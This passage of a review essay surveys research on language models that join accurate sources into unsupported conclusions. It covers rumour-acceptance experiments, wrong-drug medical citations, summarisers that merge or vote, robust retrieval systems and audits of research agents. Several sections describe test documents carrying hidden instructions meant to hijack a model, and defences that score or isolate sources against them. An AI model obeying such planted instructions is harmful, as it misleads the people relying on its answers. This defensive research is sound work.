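
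The feeds seem to have caused most of the acceptance, rather than the models' prior beliefs. In a follow-up with 158 rumours, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 5.8% without a feed and 57.2% with one. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 19.8% without a feed and 89.0% with one. Replacing only the real names in a feed with invented ones changed the rates by at most about one percentage point.

One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts placed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death, but they did not establish whether he died before the other victims. The model reported 92% confidence in its initial reading of the feed and then concluded that Merabet was the first victim. In Sydney, the posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Both are cases of route (b), in which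 the reader fills a gap with a link that no source establishes.

Telling the models to reason step by step didn't help either of the two small models the researchers tried it on. With that instruction, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 70.9% of the Charlie Hebdo rumours, up from 67.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B accepted 81.7%, up from 74.9%. If a model has already adopted an explanation, it can use the extra steps to elaborate on it.

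### Why five readers did no better than one

Hu and colleagues then combined the five runs by majority vote. Between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours were accepted in at least three runs, depending on the model family.

Voting can't be expected to do much here because it makes the model's more common answer more common still. This removes occasional slips but entrenches a misreading that the model usually makes. If a model has a 70% chance of accepting a rumour each time it reads the feed, independently of its other readings, a majority of five readings will accept the rumour 84% of the time. If the chance is 30%, a majority will accept it only 16% of the time. The model accepted one of the Putin rumours, that journalists had been told not to leave Moscow, in two runs out of five, so it was correctly left as unestablished after the vote. The model accepted the claim about Merabet in all five runs,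 so voting could not remove that error.

Five different models might make less similar mistakes than five runs of one model, but they would all still be reading posts that leave out the order in which people died. Because the evidence is shared, adding another reader can't raise the limit on the jury's accuracy, but testimony from a witness who saw who was shot first could.

The vote on Merabet would also pass both of the formal theory's tests. The answer is consistent, and it doesn't contradict anything the five readers agree on, since all five accept it. But this treats the readers as the sources, when the actual sources are the posts, none of which gives the order of deaths. If a research agent files the five readings as five notes, the next agent will find five apparent sources for a link that came from the same inference made five times.

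In a second arrangement, a judge model reviewed the original feed and the five reports, including their reasons and confidence. It accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. It overruled some majorities. For example, four of five runs accepted that the Ottawa suspect was a convert to Islam, but the judge rejected it. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had accepted 76.8% of rumours in the main test. The result is therefore evidence against asking a similar model to reread the same material, but much weaker evidence against using a stronger judge or one that can search for the missing fact.

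### Were the rumours false, and were the posts true?

In this collection, a rumour is a claim that nobody had verified when people posted it. Professional journalists later labelled the rumours, and Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) report the labels in *All-in-one*. For these six events, 402 discussion threads carried rumours labelled false and 688 carried rumours labelled unverified. These total 1,090, the number of rumours in the experiment, and 63% of them are unverified. Some of the unverified rumours may be true.

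The acceptance rates therefore measure how often models accept unsupported conclusions, but not how many of those conclusions were false. There is some evidence that models accepted false conclusions about as often as the rest. In the Germanwings material, 77% of the rumour threads used were labelled false, and the proprietary models' average acceptance rate was 64.7%. In the Ferguson material, only 3% were labelled false, and the average rate was 68.3%.

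The figure of 1,090 also overstates the variety of the test, because it counts threads, and many threads can repeat one rumour. Kochkina and colleagues note that the Putin event centres on a single rumour story, yet it contributes 126 of the 1,090 threads. Judging by the published percentages, the main experiment appears to have used far fewer claims. For the Putin event, ten of the 14 models have acceptance rates that are multiples of one thirtieth, such as 16.7%, 63.3% and 70.0%. Five runs on each of six claims would produce such rates, whereas five runs on each of 126 claims would almost never do so. The same reasoning applied to the other events gives a total of about 158 claims, which matches the number of rumours that Hu and colleagues used in their later tests after removing duplicates. Testing 158 claims on 14 models still provides a lot of evidence for the overall finding, but the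 Putin figures would rest on only six claims.

It is harder to tell how true the posts were. The researchers drew on threads labelled "true" or "non-rumour", and "non-rumour" covers everything on Twitter that was not a rumour, whether or not anyone had checked it. GPT-4.1-mini composed the feeds and also checked each post against the source material. If it added a detail while composing and missed it while checking, the experiment could have treated a false statement as true.

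The question was also a little unfair. The models had to answer "true" or "false", so "false" had to cover both claims that the posts contradicted and claims that they left open. Some feeds also came close to stating the rumour. The Ottawa feed mentioned reports that the suspect had converted. These reports make it more likely that the suspect was a convert, so a careful reader might say that the feed loosely supports the claim, though it doesn't prove it. The Merabet case is clearer because nothing in the posts bears on who died first.

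### Influential posts and good evidence look alike

Hu and colleagues tested whether removing the most persuasive post from a misleading feed would change a model's verdict, using six open-weight models and 223 feeds. They showed a model each post alone, measured how far it moved the model towards the rumour, and deleted the post with the largest effect. This reversed a "true" verdict in an average of 15.5% of the feeds, against 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. The chosen post therefore mattered more than a random one, but in most cases the verdict didn't depend on it.

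The researchers also inserted the same posts into ordinary reports of the same event. Belief in the rumour barely changed on average across the six models. A post can therefore help mislead readers in one setting but not in another, as expected if the error comes from how the reader combines the posts.

A post can also be persuasive because it is good evidence. To separate how persuasive posts are from how good their evidence is, the researchers built small artificial worlds in which they knew every fact. Each world consists of things linked by one relation, such as one event coming before another or one place lying inside another. A set of posts supports a claim if the links they report form a chain from the first thing in the claim to the second. For example, if one post says the bell rang before the gate opened, and another says the gate opened before the band played, together they establish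 that the bell rang before the band played.

Three models read 48 feeds whose posts did establish the claim, and accepted it in 96.3% to 100% of cases, whether the support was direct or took several steps. These models could evidently follow a valid chain, or at least they said yes when there was one. (A model that accepted everything would also score 100%.)

The researchers then measured how unevenly the posts within a feed affected a model. In the Twitter material, unevenness was a moderately useful warning sign. When a misleading feed was compared with an ordinary one, the misleading feed had the more uneven effect 72% of the time. In the artificial worlds, unevenness was useless for telling valid support from invalid. The researchers chose a cut-off that only 10% of plain lists of short fragments exceeded. Depending on the model, between 73% and 100% of the misleading feeds exceeded it,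 and so did between 81% and 100% of the feeds with valid evidence. A filter based on unevenness would therefore remove valid evidence, such as the proof about the bell, as well as misleading material, such as the rumour about Merabet.

### A monitor that looks for one decisive post

A post's influence on a model's belief therefore can't show whether the post justifies that belief. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the posts support the claim. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each post, if accurate, would by itself make the claim certain. It separately classifies posts that only make the claim plausible, count against it, or are unrelated to it. The monitor raises an alarm when the feed as a whole pushes the model strongly toward the claim but no single post establishes it.

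When the alarm went off, the model under test received a warning that the claim was unverified. It could also answer "uncertain", which was a new option. The test set contained 158 rumours and 80 claims labelled true, with feeds composed in the same way for both. Accepting a true claim or declining a rumour counted as correct. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points across four open-weight models. In a version with fictional names and newly composed feeds, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

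These gains look smaller when compared with a model that declined every claim, which would be right about all 158 rumours and wrong about all 80 true claims, for an accuracy of 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models reached between 68.3% and 76.8% in the fictional version, and each scored lower in the original version. Some of the improvement must come from greater reluctance to say yes, which the new "uncertain" option would encourage even without a warning.

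Still, the monitor's output helps distinguish true claims from rumours. It found a decisive post in 31 of the 80 feeds about true claims and in only 10 of the 158 feeds about rumours. A system that accepted the claims for which the monitor found such a post and declined the rest would be right 75.2% of the time. This is better than declining everything, but the system would still decline 49 of the 80 true claims.

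Some of those 49 refusals may have been correct responses to the evidence. The same process produced the feeds for true claims and for rumours, and it left out source items that stated the claim outright. A feed could therefore easily promote a true claim without establishing it. The monitor is meant to check whether a post supports the claim, so refusing in that case would be correct, but the refusal is scored as an error because the claim is true.

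Other refusals would be mistakes, because the monitor doesn't combine posts. It may use an earlier post to work out whom "he" refers to, but not as a second premise. In the example of the shop that shuts whenever it snows, neither the rule nor the report of snow is decisive alone, so the monitor would class both as suggestive and could warn against a valid conclusion. The same problem would arise with the bell and the band. Hu and colleagues give a similar case from the air crash, where establishing that a plane descended rapidly requires comparing altitude readings from different times. The monitor found a decisive post for two of the eight true claims based on interpreting several facts in this way.

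Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor so that it lists the premises a conclusion needs, links each premise to a post and checks the steps between them. For the plane, it would have to confirm that both readings belong to the same aircraft. It would accept the conclusion about the closed shop but still reject the one about the first victim, because no post supplies the premise about the order of deaths. This is much harder than labelling one post at a time, and they haven't tested it.

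The single-post rule makes more sense for simple factual claims. About three-quarters of the rumours in the test concerned one fact, such as a count or someone's identity, and it is reasonable to want a source that states that fact. Even then, the monitor checks only what a post would establish if it were accurate, so a mistaken post announcing that several gunmen had coordinated the Ottawa attack would fully satisfy it.

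### Real evidence about the wrong drug

In the rumour experiment, the models added something that the posts did not contain. A model can also misuse medical evidence that is fully stated and properly cited. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studied answers in which a model presents clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X helps with a certain disease, and the search returns a trial in which drug Y helped. An answer that credits the result to drug X can cite a real trial and report its numbers exactly, but still be wrong about which drug the trial tested.

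This is route (c), the joining of statements about different things. The false biographies in Chiang and Lee's study arose when two people shared a name, which can easily confuse human readers too. Two drugs with different names should be easier to keep apart.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the hardest conditions, which were designed to provoke the error, the models made it in 8% to 87% of cases. Models with extra medical or biomedical training did no better, with error rates of up to 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specialisation made the problem worse. One guess is that training on medical text makes a model quicker to produce the confident clinical statement that the question invites.

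The researchers then removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents. The models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug but made evidence up instead, so removing that material isn't enough to make them report that the documents contain no evidence about the drug in question. Both errors seem to be ways of supplying an answer that the documents lack, which would make the wrong-drug error similar to that of a reader who fills a gap between two posts. The difference matters for detection because only the misattributed evidence has a real source.

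Rates from the hardest conditions are a poor guide to ordinary use. The team also examined a deployed retrieval system, using questions about 740 pairs of drugs and diseases. The error appeared in 7.8% of cases, or about 58 pairs. For recently approved drugs, the rate was 13.6%. New drugs usually have fewer publications behind them, so a search may be more likely to return trials of something else. These figures come from one system, and one with better retrieval might make fewer errors, but an error in one of 13 answers is a high rate for questions about treatment.

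Caruzzo and colleagues found that a separate check on whether the cited evidence applied to the drug in the question worked well. Measured against human judgments, 97.0% of the answers it flagged had the error, and it caught 98.7% of the answers that did. At that rate, it would miss about one of the roughly 58 faulty pairs. The check succeeds where general checks on support fail because it tests only which drug the trial is about. It would not help in the Merabet case, because every post in that feed is about the right person.

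A vote among several models wouldn't help much here either. If they all received the same trial of drug Y and tended to credit its results to drug X, their agreement would reflect the retrieved documents and that shared tendency. Searching again for trials of drug X could change the answer, even if the search found none.

### Accurate answers that leave the reader to go wrong

In the drug study, the answer itself contains the mistake. Wong and colleagues looked at medical answers in which every line can be accurate and the patient makes the mistake when reading them. Their 178 searches included some about disputed diagnoses, where answers to questions about symptoms often failed to mention the dispute. Most of the other searches concerned 28 medical procedures.

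In searches for the complications of a procedure, Google's AI Overview gave figures on how often complications occurred for only 4% of queries, and Perplexity for 5%. They mentioned the procedure's benefits for 6% and 10% of queries, respectively. A patient who reads a list of complications may assume they are common, even though the list doesn't include rates. This is another example of route (b), with the model writing the fragments and a person filling the gap.

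Wong and colleagues argue that a doctor asked about a procedure's complications would guess that the patient is deciding whether to have it, and would answer accordingly. One can object that the patient asked for a list and received one. That objection has some force for a short answer, which has to omit something, but much less for their example about breast surgery. When a user searched for whether to get a double mastectomy, the answer said that many patients choose one for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. The cited page supported that statement, but it also made clear that the operation offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. The answer omitted this, so it reported the patients' hope without saying that the hope is mistaken for most of them.

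Some of the misleading answers belong to route (c), because a word changes meaning between question and answer. A search for the most common cancer among millennials produced a list of cancers that are more common in that generation than in others. A cancer can be rare at every age and still top such a list, so someone who wanted to know which cancers millennials get most often would come away with the wrong ranking.

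These results describe the answers, so they don't measure how many patients would be misled. Another model, GPT-4o, did most of the labelling, with human spot checks.

The wording of a question can also affect which sources are cited. Wong and colleagues asked Google and Perplexity why each procedure is safe and, separately, why it is dangerous. On average, only 16% of the pages Google cited in either answer appeared in both, compared with 31% for Perplexity. When the two answers shared a page, they drew on very different parts of it. A patient who asks why a hysterectomy is dangerous will therefore find several reputable sources that all seem to agree. Counting those sources, or asking five models to read them, would confirm the danger every time, because the evidence was already selected by the wording of the question.

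## Experiments: summarisers with an explicit combining step

A language model that reads several documents and writes one answer must combine them, but nobody has written down the rule it uses. Its answer can depend on the order of the documents. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models health questions from the *HealthContradict* (2025) benchmark, together with both correct and contradictory documents. Reversing the order of the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers. Any rule that meets List and Pettit's anonymity requirement would have given the same answer in both orders.

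A designer can instead choose the combining rule and use the model mainly to read the sources and write the summary. The designer can then work out in advance which mistakes the rule allows.

### Film reviews: merge first, then write

Aghaebe and colleagues built a summariser of this kind. Their data covered 914 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with about 94 critics' reviews per film and about 21 words per review. The summariser works in three steps:

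1. *Extract.* A language model reads each review and records the critic's opinion of seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. Many reviews say nothing about some of these.
2. *Merge.* The system considers all $2^7 = 128$ possible sets of positive and negative verdicts and picks the one with the smallest total distance from the critics, ignoring missing opinions. If several sets tie, it averages them.
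3. *Write.* A model turns each verdict into a sentence about the film, then summarises the seven sentences in a paragraph. It doesn't see the reviews.

Merging by total distance differs from voting only when integrity constraints rule out some answers. The general definition that Aghaebe and colleagues give has room for constraints, but the procedure they describe for the films has none, so all 128 sets are allowed. The total distance is then just a sum of seven separate parts:

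$$D = D_{\text{plot}} + D_{\text{themes}} + \dots + D_{\text{overall success}}.$$

If critics' opinions are either positive or negative, each part of the total counts the critics who disagree with the verdict on that aspect. The verdict on one aspect doesn't restrict the verdicts on the others, so the system minimises the total by siding with the majority on each. Merging is therefore the same as majority voting in this case, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative.

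The merged verdict also does not show how divided the critics were. If 50 critics praise the plot and 44 pan it, the verdict is "positive", just as it would be if all 94 had praised it. Only an exact tie produces a verdict between positive and negative. This is strange for a system meant to preserve disagreement, and it makes the results harder to interpret.

The main comparison was with *Fusion-of-N*, in which the model itself reads all the reviews and fuses them into a summary. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of ten on several criteria, including contrast (whether the summary makes disagreements among reviewers clear) and groundedness (whether the reviews support its claims).

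| Model writing the summary | Contrast: Fusion-of-N | Contrast: merging first | Groundedness: Fusion-of-N | Groundedness: merging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 2.16 | 7.94 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 4.96 | 8.31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 8.19 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 8.73 | 8.20 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 8.11 | 8.52 |

Merging helped the two Llama models greatly, but the improvement may have come from the shorter input rather than the merging rule. For one film, both models responded to the full set of reviews with programming instructions or code instead of a summary. Seven short sentences are much easier to summarise than 94 reviews. A fairer comparison would have given the models a short list of counts, such as "50 critics liked the plot and 44 didn't".

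The Qwen models did about equally well either way, but GPT-5's contrast score fell by a point and a half. GPT-5 could presumably detect the critics' disagreement in the reviews, but the merged verdicts no longer contained it. A second baseline, which had models answer questions about the reviews before summarising, scored worst on contrast, between 1.95 and 2.78 for the four smaller models.

Summaries written from seven bare verdicts scored above 6 for contrast, which is surprising. The published example, for the film *The Words*, suggests an explanation. Working from merged verdicts, the smaller Llama model wrote a summary with praise for the performances and visuals and criticism of the plot, script and pacing. This contrasts aspects of the film but doesn't show that any two critics disagreed. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrast between aspects as well as between critics. Aghaebe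 and colleagues also inspected summaries of 50 films themselves and saw the same pattern as in the scores, but they chose films on which the scores diverged.

The experiment tests how faithfully a summary reflects a range of opinions. It doesn't test whether the system prevents contradictions, because the system has no rule that its verdicts could break. Suppose three critics agree that a film succeeds only if its plot, performances and pacing all work, and each dislikes a different one. The merged verdicts would be that all three aspects work but the film fails. A constraint stating the critics' shared standard would prevent this. The merged result would then be one critic's view, as it was for the three employees deciding on a safety guard.

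The missing constraint probably does little harm in film reviews, since few readers expect opinions about visuals and pacing to combine into a verdict. It would matter much more in a medical summary, where a diagnosis limits which treatments are appropriate.

### Scoring sources by their agreement

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, start from the worry that websites will slant their pages to get into AI-written summaries. Their system evaluates each source in turn:

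1. A model drafts a summary from all the *other* sources and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The system scores the source by how far its agreement with the others exceeds chance.

The system then discards the low-scoring sources, and the model writes a new summary from the rest. Leaving a source out of the draft prevents its content from determining which claims are used to score it.

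The score is the rate at which two sources take the same stance on the same claim, minus the rate at which one source's stance on one claim matches the other's stance on a different claim. Suppose half the claims are true, and two sources each independently judge 80% of them correctly. They agree on the same claim $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Their stances on different claims match 50% of the time by chance, so the score is 0.18. Two sources that deny everything match 100% of the time in both comparisons and score zero.

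In general, if a proportion $\pi$ of the claims are true, the expected score for sources $i$ and $j$ is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\eta_i\eta_j.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that a source addresses a claim, and $\eta$ is how much more likely it is to support a true claim than a false one. (In the example, $\eta$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.)

Jiang and colleagues prove that as the number of claims grows, a source that checks its facts and reports them honestly does at least as well at getting into the summary as it would under any other strategy. It does strictly better than a source whose statements ignore the evidence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. It also offers a different kind of protection from Dietrich and List's theorems on manipulation, where a source wants to move the answer towards its own beliefs.

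The proof assumes that the claims are independent of one another, so it does not cover connected claims. It also assumes that the sources' errors are independent and that the other sources are informative on average. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-copies break the assumption of independent errors and suggest removing them beforehand.

The experiment tested the system on 300 questions from each of two collections, Natural Questions and ClashEval. Each question came with four accurate documents, one deceptive one, and one containing hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that a reference text supports.

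| Method | Natural Questions: precision | Natural Questions: correct answers | ClashEval: precision | ClashEval: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 38.3% | 22.7% | 39.6% | 3.3% |
| Model told to include only majority claims | 39.6% | 24.3% | 48.6% | 6.3% |
| Draft filtered to majority claims, then rewritten | 44.6% | 34.0% | 46.3% | 14.0% |
| Sources scored and filtered | 81.0% | 70.7% | 86.4% | 74.3% |

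This is a large improvement, but it isn't good evidence against majority voting. Four of the six documents were accurate, so a vote among them should have favoured the right answer. But the third method took its claims from a draft based on all six documents, including the one with the hidden instructions. If those instructions made the draft leave out the right answer, voting could not have recovered it. A better test of voting would collect claims from each document separately.

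The accurate documents were also unusually alike, because three paraphrased the same reference text and the fourth summarised it. They agreed because they shared a source, so if the reference text had been wrong, the system would have favoured the four documents that repeated its mistake. The experiment shows that the system can separate a group of near-copies from two outliers.

Even the accurate summary scored below the cut-off of 0.06 on average, with 0.040 on Natural Questions and 0.050 on ClashEval, while the paraphrases averaged between 0.08 and 0.10. A short document addresses fewer claims, which lowers $\alpha$ and therefore the score. The only museum page that gives the January opening hours could score low in the same way. The draft used to judge it comes from the other pages, so the draft never mentions January, and the page's most useful sentence does not raise its score.

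In another test on ClashEval, four colluding documents contradicted every claim, two were truthful, and one was written to hijack the model. A majority-based score ranked the four colluding documents highest, and the resulting summaries answered 18.7% of the questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues' system scored those four almost zero, and 75.3% of its answers were correct. But the four were easy to detect because they contradicted every claim. If four pages contained the same detailed false story, they would agree on each claim far more often than chance predicts, which would raise their scores under this system.

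### What filtering leaves behind

Both kinds of filter have trouble with logically connected claims. Suppose the three employees have each written a report, and a draft summary accepts all three premises and recommends buying the guard. A filter that keeps only the claims that most reports support deletes the recommendation but leaves the premises that imply it, so the model may well restore the recommendation when it rewrites the summary, or the reader may infer it. If the draft had said that the company should *not* buy the guard, all four claims would have passed the filter, and the summary would contradict itself.

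Scoring the sources doesn't solve the problem either. Any two employees agree on two of these four claims, one premise and the conclusion. This is exactly the agreement expected by chance, since each employee accepts two claims and rejects two. All three reports therefore have an expected score of zero, even though their authors reasoned consistently. If the employees agreed on enough other claims to pass the cut-off, their reports would tend to pass together, and the model would again have to combine three conflicting reports by itself.

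### Answering from each document separately

Other systems have the model answer the question several times, using different documents each time, and then combine the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as RobustRAG, to limit the damage from malicious pages. A page with hidden instructions can then corrupt only the answers written from it.

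One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone. Another version chooses each new word (or part of a word) as the model writes. It adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate when given each passage separately, and usually picks the candidate with the highest total. Each choice becomes part of the text the model continues, so this is a form of deciding in order.

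On a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages (usually one in ten). Ordinary RAG has no such guarantee. The proof is about malicious passages, but honest passages can also produce a false answer when combined.

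Voting on keywords is particularly risky because keywords lose the connections between facts. If the passages cover both Dick Hanleys, the surviving keywords, which RobustRAG sorts alphabetically, might include "1936", "1970", "football" and "swimmer". The list doesn't show which date belongs to which man, so the model could easily merge them into the same composite person that Chiang and Lee found.

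*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the documents intact. It answers the question from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It then finds the largest group of documents in which no two answers contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of the group with higher-ranked search results. Finally, the language model answers the question from the documents in that group.

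With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, this system answered 76% of the news questions correctly when there was no attack, and ordinary RAG answered 77%. When the top-ranked document contained malicious instructions, the system scored 70% and ordinary RAG scored 49%. On writing biographies without an attack, the system scored 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61, probably because a biography needs more than a list of keywords.

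Shen and colleagues prove that if attackers control at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker makes few errors, the probability of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But the proof treats any contradiction between two honest documents as an error by the checker, so it doesn't cover honest authors who disagree. In practice, the system would discard whichever of their documents belonged to the smaller group.

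For a question with one short answer, the largest group usually consists of the documents that give the most common answer, so the system is close to a conclusion-based vote. Longer answers are harder, because checking pairs isn't enough. For example, one page might say that Anna is older than Ben, another that Ben is older than Carla, and a third that Carla is older than Anna. Any two of these claims could be true together, so the system keeps all three, even though they can't all be true.

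Answering from each document separately can also lose conclusions that depend on several documents. A model that sees only the page with the shop's rule about snow, or only the weather report, should answer "I don't know" when asked whether the shop is open. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues removed documents that produced this answer before looking for contradictions, so both pages would be removed.

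For larger searches, the method samples small sets of documents and answers from each set, which gives the model a chance to combine documents. With the paper's settings of 20 samples, two draws per sample and a strong preference for high-ranked documents, even the top two of 50 documents would appear together in at least one sample in only about 31% of runs.

The last step can still produce a conclusion that contradicts every source. In the example of Sunday lunch on the island, each of the four friends' reports leads to the answer "lunch won't work". These answers don't contradict one another, so the system keeps all four reports and has the model answer from them together. If the model counts the friends' views on each condition, it will conclude that lunch will work. The system could detect this by checking the final answer against the four separate answers it already has. That would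 take little extra computation, but the published procedure doesn't include it.

### Reporting a conflict instead of resolving it

Discarding the smaller group also hides the disagreement from the reader. The system in *EvidentialRAG* (2026) instead answers directly when the evidence is consistent, explains the disagreement when the conflict is material, and declines to answer when the evidence is inadequate. It can also classify a passage as uninformative, so a passage that doesn't mention a claim need not count as rejecting it.

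*Entropic Claim Resolution* (2026) describes a system that keeps gathering evidence until the claims are settled. In a test with 300 questions, the researchers added pairs of directly contradictory claims to the evidence. Ordinary RAG behaved as before, while the new system stopped reaching a settled state. The paper notes that this was bound to happen, because the system's definition of a settled state excludes explicit contradictions. The test confirms that the rule works for a claim and its opposite, but it doesn't show whether the system would detect a contradiction spread over three claims, like the one about Anna, Ben and Carla.

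Declining to answer can be a mistake if the conflict is only apparent. *BioDivergence* (2026) is a benchmark of medical abstracts whose findings seem to conflict because their contexts differ, and direct contradictions are rare in its data. If a treatment works in adults but not in children, a system that labels the two findings as contradictory may discard one of two true documents. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports a possible example of this. Self-RAG, an earlier system that critiques its own evidence, answered 47.8% of questions correctly on a collection of conflicting evidence, compared with 49.2% for ordinary RAG. The paper suggests that Self-RAG removes too much contradictory evidence.

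ConflictRAG detects conflicts before answering, and it beat the other systems by 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points on three collections. A language model graded the answers, so the paper also tested whether the format of ConflictRAG's answers had raised their scores. Removing the notes about conflicts lowered the scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points. Even on the cautious assumption that the other systems gained nothing from their own formats, ConflictRAG's advantage was 3.1 to 3.7 points. The film study also used a model as judge, so a similar check would have been useful there.

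A single score can also hide the difference between reaching the right conclusion and reporting the evidence fairly. The benchmark *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (November 2026) grades the two separately. An answer can match the reference conclusion and still fail because it omits the evidence against that conclusion. The benchmark also checks that an answer's stated limitations don't negate its main conclusion.

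### The rule behind each system

Each system below has a stated rule for part of the work, but in most of them the model still has to do some of the combining.

| System | What its rule does | Closest formal procedure | What the model still combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghaebe and colleagues | Takes the majority verdict on each aspect | Claim-by-claim majority, ignoring silent sources | Only the wording of the verdicts |
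| Majority filter tested by Jiang and colleagues | Keeps draft claims that most sources support | Claim-by-claim majority | The draft and the final summary |
| Jiang and colleagues | Keeps sources that agree more than chance predicts | Selection of sources | Everything in the remaining sources |
| Xiang and colleagues, keywords | Keeps words that appear in enough answers | Threshold vote on words | The connections between the words |
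| Xiang and colleagues, word by word | Adds up the probabilities for each next word | Weighted vote in a fixed order | Documents in the same group, if groups contain several |
| Shen and colleagues | Keeps the largest group without contradictory pairs | Close to a vote on the conclusion for short answers | Everything in the remaining documents |

None of these rules accounts for how several claims jointly restrict one another. The experiments had little need for this, since most of the questions had one short answer and the film aspects had no stated connections. None of the experiments measured how often the output contained a conclusion that every source rejected.

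Such a test would be easy to build. It could give each system sets of reports like those of the three employees and count how often the summary recommends the guard. It should also include pairs like the snow report and the shop's rule, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by never combining anything.

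## Observation: audits of research agents and public incidents

In an experiment, researchers choose the documents and know what each one establishes. A research agent finds its own documents, and several models may rewrite the material before a reader sees it. To learn how often such a system combines true material into a false conclusion, someone has to examine its finished reports in detail.

Hirsch and colleagues did this for MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, which in May 2026 were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of 100 research questions. All three have searchers, researchers and an orchestrator. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report one chapter at a time for the orchestrator to edit.

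### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Comparing a finished sentence with the pages it cites can reveal that the citation fails, but not where the trouble began. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. A language model, GPT-5 mini, worked through up to four questions per sentence:

1. Does the material support the whole sentence? If not, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
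2. Does the material still support it without the parts that have no citation? If not, the agent *relied on uncited input*.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, it is *uncited output*.
4. Do its citations cover the material it depends on? If not, it has *insufficient citations*.

When a sentence in the final report fails the ordinary citation check, the method applies these questions to the agent that wrote it. If that agent made no mistake, the method moves back to whichever agent wrote the supporting passages and continues until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

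One of the published traces concerns the US Space Force. AI-Q's search service summarised several pages about the force's new office for operations between the Earth and the Moon, and about a test of Oracle-M, a system for tracking objects there. The summary added that the tracking data would go into shared databases for military and civilian users, a commitment that appears in none of the pages. A researcher agent copied the claim into its notes with links to two of the pages, and the orchestrator put it in the report with links to three. Both agents were faithful to what they had received. A reader who follows the links will find real articles on the right subject, which makes the error hard to notice. (The Space Force may in fact have such a plan. The trace establishes only that the pages didn't mention it.)

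### One document or several

Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each of 20 questions. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched human annotators' on 76% of 50 test sentences, so gaps of a few points in this table mean little, but some gaps are much larger.

| Share of samples with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
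| Summaries of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The error rate was 62.0% for summaries of several documents and 0.9% to 14.9% for summaries of single documents, but this difference is weak evidence on its own that combining documents causes the errors. The 62.0% comes from one system, which bought its summaries from a commercial search service called Tavily, and the audit does not separate the effect of reading several pages from the quality of Tavily's model. The model clearly matters, since MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarise one page at a time and TrajectoryKit makes mistakes about 16 times as often. A summary of one document also has only one source to cite, so there are fewer ways to get it wrong.

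Comparisons within a single system are better evidence. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano to write one-page summaries and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to combine them. GPT-5 mini made mistakes in 46.6% of its sentences as researcher and 61.6% as reporter, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5 nano. Hallucinations made up 92% of the researcher's mistakes, or about 43% of all its sampled sentences, so missing citations don't explain the gap. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every job. Its error rate rises from 14.9% for one-page summaries to 50.0% for researchers' notes and 92.5% for the final report.

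So something about the later jobs makes them harder, and in these two systems it can't be a difference in model strength. The cause could be joining facts, but an agent that combines sources also reads much more text and writes for a more demanding purpose, and Hirsch and colleagues did not vary these separately. A cleaner experiment would have one model summarise the same pages one at a time and then three at a time.

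AI-Q's orchestrator is a partial exception to the pattern. It combines more material than any other agent in the system but makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the researcher agents below it. The orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2, while the researchers run on Nemotron Nano 30B, a small open model. A strong enough model can evidently combine notes with far fewer errors, though the orchestrator's 30.9% error rate is still high.

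### What reached the final reports

Many of these mistakes never reach a reader, because the orchestrator leaves out much of what the other agents write. The finished reports still did badly:

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
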